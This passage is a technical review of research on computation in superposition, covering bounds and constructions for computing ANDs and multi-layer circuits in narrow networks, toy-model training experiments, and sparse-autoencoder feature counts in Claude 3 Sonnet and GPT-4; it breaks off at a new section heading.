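A trained network may not need its outputs in any particular order, since the next layer can adapt to whatever order it gets. If order doesn't matter, tasks differ only in which pairs they combine, and Adler and Shavit show that the bound falls from M log M bits to between M and M log M, depending on what share of all possible pairs the network has to compute. If mistakes are allowed as well, they can prove only a bound of order M. These changes remove at most the logarithm, so a layer can still compute no more features than about its number of parameters.

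### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also built networks that nearly reach the upper bound. When at most two inputs are active, these networks compute any list of M ANDs without error, using on the order of √M·log M neurons in each of a constant number of layers. A layer of width D can therefore compute about D²/log² D ANDs, which is within a factor of about log D of the upper bound.

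The construction gives each input feature a random set of neurons as its code, and the layer's activations are the sum of the codes of the active features. Averaging the activations over a feature's code gives 1 if the feature is active and a number of order 1/log M if it is not, so a threshold of one half recovers the feature's value exactly. Each AND gets a new random code, and both of its inputs connect to the neurons in that code. As before, a bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a signal only if both inputs are active. A further layer averages over each code, writes the result in a new code and rounds off the noise.

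A network can decode M features and encode them again without M neurons in between, because both steps are linear. Adler and Shavit multiply the two matrices in advance and give the network only the D × D product. Fitting M connections into D² weights adds noise of order M log² M/D² to each neuron. D must be at least of order √M·log M for this noise to be small enough to round away.

To share neurons, Hänni and colleagues give each input a code and compute the AND of any two inputs where their codes overlap, while Adler and Shavit give each output a code. Output codes work well when each input takes part in few ANDs, and Adler and Shavit use them for inputs that take part in at most M^(1/4) ANDs. An input that takes part in more would spread activity over too many output codes, so they use input codes for these inputs. ANDs that combine the two kinds of input need a third method, which includes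 a detector for when two of the inputs with many ANDs are active together.

The restriction to two active features is serious because allowing k active features multiplies the construction's width by order k·2^k·log M, and k·2^k is already 10,240 for k = 10. The width of the multi-layer construction by Hänni and colleagues grows only with k², so that construction handles many active features far better, although its width grows faster with M.

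Both constructions require sparse inputs. Ryan Williams observed, as Adler and Shavit report, that if a layer could compute ANDs on inputs with any number of active features using even slightly fewer neurons than outputs, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. The conjecture is a standard assumption about how quickly an algorithm can search a list of 0/1 vectors for a perpendicular pair.

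### One fixed task or any task on request

The two papers appear to contradict each other. M features form about M²/2 pairs, and the counting bound implies that computing the AND of every pair takes a width of at least order M·√(log M). But Hänni and colleagues compute all of these ANDs with order log⁸ M neurons, or order √M if the inputs are in superposition.

Shi and colleagues point out that the tasks are different. Computing every pairwise AND is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which task to perform, and the same random weights work for everyone. The counting bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any of M! tasks, with only its weights determining which one.

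The papers also count different resources. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, reading out the AND of A and B requires knowing which neurons A and B share and averaging them. The readout holds this information about the pair, and its weights don't count toward the width. A later layer that uses 45 million particular ANDs, each in its own way, must hold that information in its own weights, and the counting bound applies to those weights. Tolerance for errors doesn't explain the difference between the papers, because rounding a readout that is always within ε < ½ of the correct value gives the exact answer.

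The bound also need not hold for a network built to compute one particular function. For example, copying every feature to the next position in a list is one of the M! ways to move M features, but it can be described in one sentence, and a network built only for this task could have far fewer than M log M bits of parameters. The theorem shows only that almost all of the M! tasks need long descriptions. A trained model computes one function, so the bound applies to it only if that function has no regularity that would shorten its description. A long list of unrelated facts probably has little such regularity, while the rules of arithmetic have a great deal.

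Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the bound to language models. If training one architecture on differently shuffled versions of a text of r words always produced sufficiently different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters. They have not proved that the functions would always differ enough.

### Reading ANDs directly from a stored layer

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (also titled *The Ball and the Box*), Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the width of the stored layer from the number of neurons that read it. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which adds the two features' readouts and responds if the sum is high enough. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2. The question is how wide the stored layer must be for all the units to be right on a random input.

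For the best choice of threshold, they find that the width has to exceed

k·(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln M))²

when k and M/k are large. Reading the features themselves takes k·(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln M))². For 800 million features with 100 active, the formulas give about 24,000 dimensions for the ANDs and 8,900 for the features. Reading every AND directly thus takes less than three times the width of reading every feature, although there are 3 × 10¹⁷ ANDs.

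The best threshold is slightly above the halfway point between 1 and 2. Vastly more pairs have one active feature than two, so false alarms are a greater danger than misses. In simulations with 1,024 active features out of about 10¹², at 1.35 times the necessary width, a network with the higher threshold got every AND right on 3,984 of 4,096 random draws, compared with 2 when the threshold was at the halfway point.

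The paper also shows that an average error count can be misleading. Errors come in bursts, because one badly misread feature spoils every AND that uses it. In one simulation with an extremely large number of features, all 4,096 draws were free of errors, yet the calculated average was about 3 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw. Nearly all of those errors would come from draws too rare to appear in the sample.

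These results imply that the stored layer is no longer the bottleneck. A layer with 24,000 dimensions carries enough information for 3 × 10¹⁷ ANDs, but reading them all would take 3 × 10¹⁷ units, each with its own weights, so the limit on parameters remains. Storing the ANDs would also take more width than storing the inputs, because 100 active features produce 4,950 active pairwise ANDs, and the width a layer needs grows with the number of active features. A network that computes in several steps has to keep only a small selection of the possible ANDs.

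### The compressed-computation dispute

Constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that approximated 100 absolute values with 40 neurons, which was early evidence that it can. A later series of experiments on a similar task shows that it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about whether training has found such weights.

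In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. It received 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each. The trained network had a lower error than the naive solution, which gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the rest, and it spread the work for each function over several neurons. The researchers suspected that its success depended less on sparse inputs than it should under superposition, so they called it "compressed computation" and left open whether it was the same as superposition.

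Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The network first writes the 100 inputs into a 1,000-dimensional vector, along random directions that overlap slightly. A copy of this vector bypasses the neurons and goes straight to the output. Because the directions overlap, each output contains small amounts of the other inputs, and the neurons have to cancel these as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is mathematically the same as training a plain network to output ReLU(x) plus a fixed linear mixture of the inputs.

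Bhagat and colleagues then varied the mixture. Without it, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, the network immediately lost its advantage. Up to a point, a stronger mixture gave a larger advantage. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions that the mixture affected most, which also suggests that the mixture shaped the solution. They could not fully explain the network, though. Weights that they constructed from the mixture alone beat the naive solution but not the trained network.

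In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass, which also removed the mixture. (Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers.) The network again learned only 50 of the 100 functions when they trained it in the usual way, to minimize the average squared error. When they minimized the average fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

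The exponent applied to the errors affects whether a network does better to drop one function or share between two. Suppose it can either get one function right and the other wrong by 1, or share and get both wrong by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 if it drops a function and 1.125 if it shares, so dropping gives the lower total. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.63, so sharing does. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to a shared solution.

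That solution is a code much like those in the theory. Five to seven neurons compute each function, and each neuron helps compute about 11 functions on average. A positive input activates the neurons in its code, a negative input leaves them at 0, and the output weights approximately invert the input weights. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activations onto the neurons of another input's code, the strongest output was always the one for that other input. Replacing all the weights with three numbers and a list of which neurons belong to which code raised the loss by only 13 percent, whereas the naive solution's loss was 28 times the trained network's.

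The trained network computes two functions per neuron, and its outputs are systematically too small, which limits the damage from interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have not tested whether such codes, or error-correcting layers, arise in networks with several layers. Squared error was enough to produce superposition in the storage experiments of Elhage and colleagues, but not on this task. Whether a network computes in superposition depends on the task and the loss, as well as on how sparse the features are.

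### Other codes that training finds

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for the codes of Adler and Shavit in networks trained to evaluate logical formulas. In their main example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons had to report whether both inputs were true in any of eight pairs. Among the neurons that count toward a "yes", the two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights. The codes of different pairs overlapped. For instance, inputs 3 and 11 shared a code of six neurons, at least five of which also belonged to the codes of other pairs.

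This network had to compute only eight ANDs with its 16 neurons, so it could have given each AND its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that it didn't because many more solutions have overlapping codes, so training is more likely to end in one of those. Sharing neurons therefore doesn't prove that a network has too few to give each feature its own.

They also tested how many ANDs such networks can learn, using ANDs of four inputs and layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. Training errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. This limit grows in proportion to the width, much more slowly than the square of the width, but the networks were small and the limit may partly reflect how they were trained.

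Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task itself, with 100 inputs, three of them active, and usually 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 ANDs. The networks learned a different solution from the sparse connections of Hänni and colleagues. Every neuron connected to every input, with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

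| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which is reduced by averaging over the many neurons in each group. The networks used this solution even when they had enough neurons to use a separate one for each AND. When about ten or more inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

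### Readable without being used

Hänni and colleagues proved that networks with random weights already make every pairwise AND readable. Even without biases, a width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough for a linear readout to be within ε of the correct value. The readout for two features adds the activations of neurons where the features' weights have the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ.

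The reason is easiest to see when every weight is +1 or −1 and no other features are active. If only one of the two features is active, half the neurons in each group have an activation of 1 and the rest 0, so both groups average 1/2. If both features are active, the two weights cancel in each opposite-sign neuron, so that group stays at 0. In the same-sign group, half the neurons have an activation of 2 and the rest 0, for an average of 1. The difference between the group averages is therefore 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

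A probe, a readout that researchers fit to a model's activations, can thus succeed on a feature that the model does not use. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) found that probes on language models could detect whether exactly one of two features was present, even for arbitrary pairs. They also caution that the model may not use all the features that sparse autoencoders find.

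## How many whole circuits fit in a deep network

A layer can compute roughly as many new features as it has parameters. But many circuits span several layers, and errors in each layer carry over to the next. To count whole circuits, the theory models them as T small networks of width d embedded in one network of width D with the same number of layers. D is smaller than Td, so some of the small networks must share neurons. On any one input, only z circuits are active, and the rest receive only zeros.

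*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) proposed a general method for this, but its error estimates failed for networks with several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected the method in 2025 and tested it with hand-coded weights later that year in *Rotations in Superposition*.

### Giving each circuit its neurons

In the corrected construction, each layer of the large network is divided into d blocks of D/d neurons, such as ten blocks of 1,000 when D = 10,000 and d = 10. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on, so two neurons of the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network. This matters because neurons of one circuit tend to be active together, which would make interference between them especially harmful.

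Each small neuron has S copies within its block. With S = 6, a circuit uses 60 of the 10,000 large neurons. Its copies occupy the same six positions in every block, and any two circuits share at most one position.

Two circuits may coincide at most once, so they can't have a pair of positions in common. A block of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs of positions, and each circuit's six copies use 15 of them, so at most 499,500/15 = 33,300 circuits fit. The construction spaces each circuit's copies evenly, with gaps built from prime numbers so that circuits with different gaps can't coincide twice. This method is simple but fits fewer circuits than the maximum. The construction also reshuffles the positions at every layer, so that a circuit shares neurons with different circuits each time.

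The weights of the large network follow from the positions. Let wₜ be the weights of circuit t between two layers. Let Uₜ be the matrix that averages the circuit's copies in the first of these layers, and Eₜ the matrix that copies its values to their positions in the second. The large network's weights are then

W = Σ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ, summed over all T circuits.

Each term in W reads one circuit's current values, applies that circuit's weights and writes the results where the next layer reads them. W includes every circuit's term, whether or not the circuit is active.

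The error estimates assume that z is far below D/d, that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, and that the neurons of an inactive circuit are all at zero and stay there when a little noise reaches them. Linsefors and Bushnaq later added that an active circuit must not amplify noise, because otherwise even a tiny error would overwhelm the signal in a deep enough circuit.

### Noise from inactive circuits

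Suppose the network holds 4,000 circuits and one of them is active. Another circuit's six positions can coincide with the active circuit's six in 36 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so about 3.6 percent of the inactive circuits, or 144, share neurons with the active one. Averaging the six copies of such a circuit to read its value gives a sixth of the active circuit's signal instead of zero, because five copies are at zero and the sixth carries that signal.

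With one active circuit, this leak is the only error in the first layer, and it does not affect the active circuit until the second. W still includes the inactive circuits' weights, so the network multiplies each of the 144 false values by the weights of its circuit and writes the result to that circuit's new positions. About 3.6 percent of the 144 circuits, or five, again share neurons with the active circuit. Each of these five holds about a sixth of the signal, and the active circuit's readout picks up a sixth of that, or 1/36. Five such contributions with random signs add up to about √5/36, or 6 percent of the signal.

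The same steps give the general formula. The chance that two circuits share neurons is S²d/D, so about T(S²d/D)² inactive circuits pick up signal in one layer and return it in the next. Each returns 1/S² of the signal. The squares of these contributions add up to Td²/D², because S cancels. With z active circuits there are z times as many leaks, and the typical error is

√(zTd²/D²).

The T in this formula makes computing across several layers much harder than storing features. When a layer only stores features, inactive ones contribute nothing to the activations, so interference depends on how many are active. But an inactive circuit's weights remain in the network, so the noise grows with the total number of circuits.

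The first layer avoids this noise because the designer can place the inputs anywhere and can perform each circuit's first multiplication in advance. The only interference is then between active circuits, with a typical error of √((z − 1)d/D). A toy network with a single computing layer therefore lacks the main source of noise, and the solution it learns may not work in a deeper network.

If every neuron passed noise on, the error would also grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. This factor is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network does. For 4,000 circuits the factor is 2, so a 3 percent error would be about as large as the signal after five layers.

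The flat part of the ReLU prevents this growth. If only inactive circuits use a neuron, its weighted sum is zero or negative, and by assumption a little noise doesn't lift it above zero, so the neuron outputs 0 and erases the noise. Noise gets through only where an active circuit has turned the neuron on. It therefore builds up only in active circuits, and slowly, reaching about √((l − 1)zTd²/D²) after l layers. In the example, that is 19 percent of the signal after 10 layers and 63 percent after 100.

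A network built this way would have very few active neurons, 60 out of 10,000 for each active circuit. Neurons in the smallest GPT-2 are active about 20 percent of the time. This is not necessarily evidence against the construction, because a pair of ReLUs can form a function that is flat at both ends, which suppresses noise even when both neurons are on.

A more robust prediction is that each circuit uses only a small share of the neurons, because any connection that carries signal also carries noise. Linsefors has some preliminary evidence for this. Toy networks with one computing layer learned sparse connections between circuits and neurons only when noise was added to their inputs to imitate a later layer.

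### The ceiling

The average error stays below the signal only if the number of circuits, T, is below D²/(zd²). With D = 10,000, d = 10 and one active circuit (z = 1), the limit is 1,000,000 circuits. At that limit, the noise is as large as the signal by the second layer, so a working network has to hold well under 1,000,000.

A stricter requirement is that every circuit works on every input. The largest of n random errors is typically √(2 ln n) times their usual size. Here n counts every choice of z active circuits out of T, and its logarithm is about z·ln T. The worst error is therefore about

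√(2z ln T) × √(zTd²/D²),

which stays below the signal only if T ln T is below about D²/(2z²d²). Leaving out the logarithm and the constant gives a ceiling of

T ≈ D²/(z²d²).

The number of active circuits counts twice, because each one adds noise and because more active circuits can form more combinations, including some with unusually high noise.

The logarithm makes a large difference in practice. In the example with one active circuit, the worst error reaches the size of the signal at about 47,000 circuits, roughly a twentieth of the nominal million.

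The rule about shared positions leads to the same ceiling. An inactive circuit may share neurons with all z active circuits, which puts its readout off by z/S, so S must be larger than z. But with S copies of each neuron, at most about D²/(S²d²) circuits can fit if no two share more than one position. When S is close to z, this limit is about D²/(z²d²).

Storing the circuits' values would be far easier than computing them. A layer can hold about e^(D/8k) features if nearly all sets of k active features must be readable to within one half. If z circuits are active and each has d values, then k = zd, so the layer can store the values of about e^(D/8zd)/d circuits.

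| Number of circuits | Formula | D = 1,000, d = 4 | D = 10,000, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each with its own neurons | D/d | 250 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling, one active | D²/d² | 62,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Ceiling, ten active | D²/(100d²) | 625 | 10,000 |
| Stored only, one active | e^(D/8d)/d | 9 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁵³ |

With ten circuits active at once, the wider network can hold at most ten times as many circuits as it could if each had its own neurons.

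### No more operations than parameters

D²/d² is also the number of circuits whose weights would exactly fill the network. Each circuit has d² weights between two layers, the network has D², and the circuits cannot have more parameters in total than the network. Bushnaq and Mendel summarize this by saying there is no superposition in parameter space. A network cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters, even though it can represent more features than it has dimensions.

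The reason is the same as for Adler and Shavit's limit of about D²/log D on the number of ANDs. Each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and the network can store those bits only in its parameters. Bushnaq and Mendel think further work could improve the constants in their construction and perhaps remove the logarithm, but they doubt that anything will exceed this limit.

Strictly, this is a limit on bits, so it may not hold for circuits that a short rule can describe, such as the ANDs of all pairs. Circuits could also exceed the parameter count if their weights needed less precision than the network's weights provide. But one operation per parameter seems a reasonable upper limit for a large collection of unrelated circuits.

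This conclusion dates from the 2024 version and still holds after the correction. In that version, every circuit had its own random directions in the residual stream, a running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. For a single layer, the noise stayed tolerable as long as the network had about zTn parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of parameters in one circuit. Bushnaq and Mendel then treated the noise as equally small in every layer. Linsefors repeated the calculation and got the same result for one layer, but found that the noise grew too much from each layer to the next. The problem was that the step that writes the circuits' results back into the residual stream read out every circuit separately, which adds a great deal of noise.

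The corrected construction keeps noise down by giving each circuit only a few neurons. The number of circuits still grows with the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons. The large network's weights are still a sum of one part per circuit, so it may be possible to separate the weights into the individual circuits.

Bushnaq and Mendel also point out that a circuit's steps need not line up with the network's layers. One step can be spread over many layers, so someone who examined a single layer would see many unfinished computations. If circuits are shorter than the network is deep, different circuits can also occupy different layers. A network with 100 layers has room for up to 20 times as many five-layer circuits as 100-layer ones. In long circuits, noise builds up while the circuit is active, so doubling the number of layers means halving the number of circuits to keep the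 final error fixed. The ceiling of D²/(z²d²) does not account for this.

### A test with rotations

Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the corrected construction by setting a network's weights by hand. The network had a width of 1,000 and held 557 circuits of width 4, more than twice as many as would fit if each had its own neurons. Each neuron of a small circuit had six copies. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector of length 1 five times, by an angle chosen at random for that circuit.

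A plain rotation does not meet the assumptions, because it turns a small amount of noise into an equally small amount of rotated noise and never removes it. The researchers therefore gave each circuit an on switch, a number α that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. When α is 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 for any small r. The switch uses two of the circuit's four neurons. Each layer rounds α with the function that Hänni and colleagues use for error correction, so anything below ¼ becomes 0 and anything above ¾ becomes 1.

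The switches broke another assumption, that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, because all the circuits have the same switch weights. The researchers separated the mean of the circuits' weights from each circuit's difference from it. They embedded the mean through a separate matrix, balanced so that interference between circuits cancels on average.

They ran the network with each circuit active in turn, and then with 55,700 random pairs and as many random triples. An error as large as the vector itself means that a circuit does no better than always guessing zero. By this standard, the circuits worked for the following numbers of rotations:

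| Active circuits | Average circuit | All 557 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first four | first two |
| 2 | first three | first one |
| 3 | first three | none |

The error formula was accurate while errors were small, but later it greatly underestimated them. For one active circuit, it predicts an average squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations, but the measured error was at least 1.

The formula fails because it assumes that inactive circuits stay off. Once the error on an inactive circuit's switch exceeds ¼, rounding no longer removes the error. The circuit begins to turn on and opens neurons that should be closed. This lets through more noise, and that noise turns on further circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this a "seizure". As it spread through their network, the share of active neurons rose well above the predicted level.

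A second active circuit makes seizures much more likely because it can push the estimate of an inactive circuit's switch above the rounding threshold. If an inactive circuit shares neurons with one active circuit, the estimate is 1/6, which rounding removes. If it shares different neurons with two active circuits, the estimate is 2/6, which is above the threshold. With 557 circuits, a typical pair of active circuits does this to about ten others, so errors start almost immediately.

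More copies per neuron would make each leak smaller, but with seven or more, the prime-number method could not have placed as many circuits in a network of this width. Extra error-correcting layers would help with the switches, but they can correct the vectors only if the vectors are limited to a fixed set of values, since otherwise any direction might be the right one. Linsefors and Bushnaq think that more error correction could keep the circuits stable for many more layers, but that fitting in many more independent circuits would be very difficult.

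In a reply to a commenter, one of the two researchers wrote that the construction does work when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, but did not say how many circuits were active. In the main test, T(d/D)² was about 0.009. For a network of width 1,000 and circuits of width 4, the 0.004 limit allows 250 circuits, which is exactly the number that could have had their own neurons. So at the size tested, the construction stops working reliably at the point where superposition begins. The researcher conceded that networks small enough for a laptop leave little room for superposition.

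The limit is higher in wider networks. With a network width of D = 10,000 and a circuit width of d = 10, it allows 4,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each circuit had its own neurons and a nominal ceiling of 1,000,000. In general, superposition multiplies the number of circuits that fit by 0.004·D/d, so it helps only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as the circuits.

The figure of 4,000 is a rough extrapolation that assumes only T(d/D)² matters. A wider network also has room for more copies of each neuron, which would prevent many seizures and raise the figure. Circuits with more than a few layers, or more circuits active at once, would lower it. The test mainly shows that the formula D²/(z²d²) can overstate what this construction achieves by a factor of hundreds.

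Language models nevertheless memorize a vast number of facts and passages. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively suggest two explanations. Memorization may need only shallow circuits, where errors have few layers in which to build up. Many facts may also share a circuit. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both end in "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons for both.

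Bushnaq adds that early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 into independent parts rarely found more parts than a layer has neurons. Bushnaq expects wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight.

### Exact computation for one active circuit

When only one circuit is active at a time, a network can reach the nominal ceiling without error. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) divides the layer into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns one circuit to each pair of blocks (i, j), for a total of D²/d² circuits.

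The input to circuit (i, j) starts in block i, next to a code that identifies both blocks. The code for j adds a huge negative number to every block of the next layer except j, so only block j can be active there. The d × d weights from block i to block j are used only by this circuit and carry out its first layer. The code for i supplies the circuit's biases. In the following layer the blocks switch roles, and the values go back from j to i through another set of weights that no other circuit uses. The computation alternates between the two blocks until it is finished.

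The code adds few neurons. It needs a separate neuron for each possible value of one of the two blocks, which adds D/d neurons, and only a binary number for the other. The full width is D + D/d + ⌈log₂(D/d)⌉. The network also needs two more layers than the circuits, to move the input into its block and the output out again. For D = 10,000 and d = 10, a width of 11,010 holds exactly 1,000,000 circuits. Gibson tested a slightly wider version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 and D = 1,024. The test covered only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so further layers work in the same way.

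Gibson compares the result with a maximum found by counting parameters and assuming that different parameters always produce different behavior. For circuits of width 8 with six layers, a network of the improved design has enough parameters for about 24,900 circuits, but it holds 16,384, about two thirds of the maximum. Most of the shortfall comes from the two extra layers, where most of the weights go unused.

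Gibson is skeptical of any construction that allows noise between layers, because a neural network can enormously magnify a small change in its activations. A worst-case guarantee has to multiply the noise by the largest possible magnification in every layer. If each of ten layers could double an error, the total factor would be 1,024. The formulas for very wide networks leave out such factors, so they are of little use for estimating the capacity of a particular network. Gibson prefers constructions that work perfectly with a known probability and otherwise fail completely, because their capacity can be stated in actual numbers.

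The rotation test supports this criticism, since the noisy construction failed far below its nominal limit. But the exact construction works only when one circuit is active. If circuits (1, 2) and (3, 4) were active together, the code for block 2 would silence block 4 and the code for block 4 would silence block 2, so neither circuit would produce any output. The network could run them one after the other, but z active circuits would then take about z times as many layers.

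This workaround suggests that the ceiling of D²/(z²d²) falls too steeply with z. It uses about z times the parameters to run z of the D²/d² circuits, so the number of circuits per parameter scales as 1/z instead of 1/z². However, the network must be much deeper.

A commenter on Gibson's post raised another problem with any count of this kind. The designer may choose how the inputs enter the network, so the input to each circuit could include a description of that circuit's weights. The network would then need only one mechanism that runs whatever circuit the input describes. It would appear to hold any number of circuits, even though the information about them was stored outside it. Gibson accepted the objection and suggested counting only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width, because an input of D numbers can't describe a circuit with many more than D weights.

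### Circuits that feed one another

These results all cover circuits that run in parallel without exchanging information. A real model presumably uses the output of some circuits as the input of others. Bushnaq and Mendel wrote in 2024 that nothing in their construction prevents chaining circuits like this, so it could represent a computation of any shape. The corrected derivation does not cover chained circuits, and its ceiling might not apply to them directly.

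Recording the connections would use some of the network's parameters, though probably not many. Identifying one circuit out of a million takes about 20 bits, while one layer of a circuit of width 10 has 100 weights, or 1,600 bits at 16 bits each. Reading from a handful of other circuits would therefore add little to a circuit's size, but a circuit that read from hundreds could need more bits for its connections than for its weights.

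Errors are likely to be a greater problem. The formula for the noise treats the errors of different circuits as independent and so partly cancelling. If two circuits take their input from the same faulty output, their errors are correlated and can add up. Circuits that perform similar tasks could share some of their machinery to save parameters, but their errors may then point in the same direction and also add up.

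Connected circuits would also have to turn one another on and off. In the rotation test, the input determined which circuits were active, and the same circuits stayed active in every layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq chose this for convenience. They expect that in a real network, the results of earlier layers determine which circuits later layers use. A network could protect fixed switches by storing them once and copying them forward, but it has to compute changing switches from noisy values. In the test, errors in the switches set off the seizures.

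## Counts of features found in real language models

The number of features a trained model holds has to be measured, because theory gives only an upper limit on how many a layer can hold. Nearly all published counts come from sparse autoencoders, so they are counts of latents, the entries in an autoencoder's learned list.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a count

Researchers first record a model's activations at one place, usually the residual stream at a single layer, while the model reads a large amount of text. Each token gives a list x of D numbers. The autoencoder turns x into an activation for every latent i,

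fᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and then tries to rebuild x as a sum of directions uᵢ, each multiplied by its latent's activation:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ uᵢ.

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to make the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ |uᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each token with few latents, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

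Researchers set the size of the dictionary in advance, so the only count they can measure is the number of latents that remain in use. A latent that is 0 on every input gets no training signal, because the ReLU is flat where its output is 0, and it may never become active again. Researchers call such latents dead and usually report how many are live.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The best-known counts come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

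| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each dictionary explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

Some of these latents clearly correspond to something the model uses. One was active on code that adds numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. Forcing this latent to five times its maximum on code that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model give the output as 3 and generate text saying that the function returns a sum. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so most latents in that dictionary do not simply duplicate single neurons.

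The last step in the table made the dictionary eight times as large but gave only about 4.4 times as many live latents. The training method is a likelier reason for this than Sonnet running out of features. Shi and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers trained 16 million latents on GPT-4 with only 7 percent dead, which leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in the larger dictionary for Sonnet. The OpenAI autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each token and trains dead latents to fit the remaining error.

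Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how many tokens the researchers check. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate in a sample of ten million tokens. A latent that activates on one token in 12 million has a 43 percent chance of not activating in such a sample, so some of the latents they counted as dead may only have been rare.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

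Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt that named it, took the five most active latents, and had Sonnet describe what each one responded to. A person judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about the concept.

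Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended mainly on how often the concept's name occurred in text like the training data. Elements that people often write about almost always had a latent, and obscure ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. For a dictionary with 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than once per 12 million tokens.

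Templeton and colleagues tentatively connect this to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is roughly n times rarer than the most common one. If a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency, the rarest concept in a dictionary with n live latents has a frequency proportional to 1/n. A dictionary would then need around a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

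A dictionary with a billion latents for a layer of width 8,192 would have 16 trillion parameters, because each latent has two vectors of length 8,192. That is more than 200 times as many as a 70-billion-parameter model has, and the dictionary would cover only one layer. The amount of training text would also grow in proportion to the number of latents if each latent requires a fixed number of examples of its concept. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains, and that finding all of them would take much more computation than training the model had.

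The test does not show why a rare concept lacks a latent. Sonnet and the autoencoders were trained on similar text, so the model may barely represent the concept, or the autoencoder may have had too few examples of it. A concept without its own latent may also be captured by several latents together. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

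### Dictionaries since 2024

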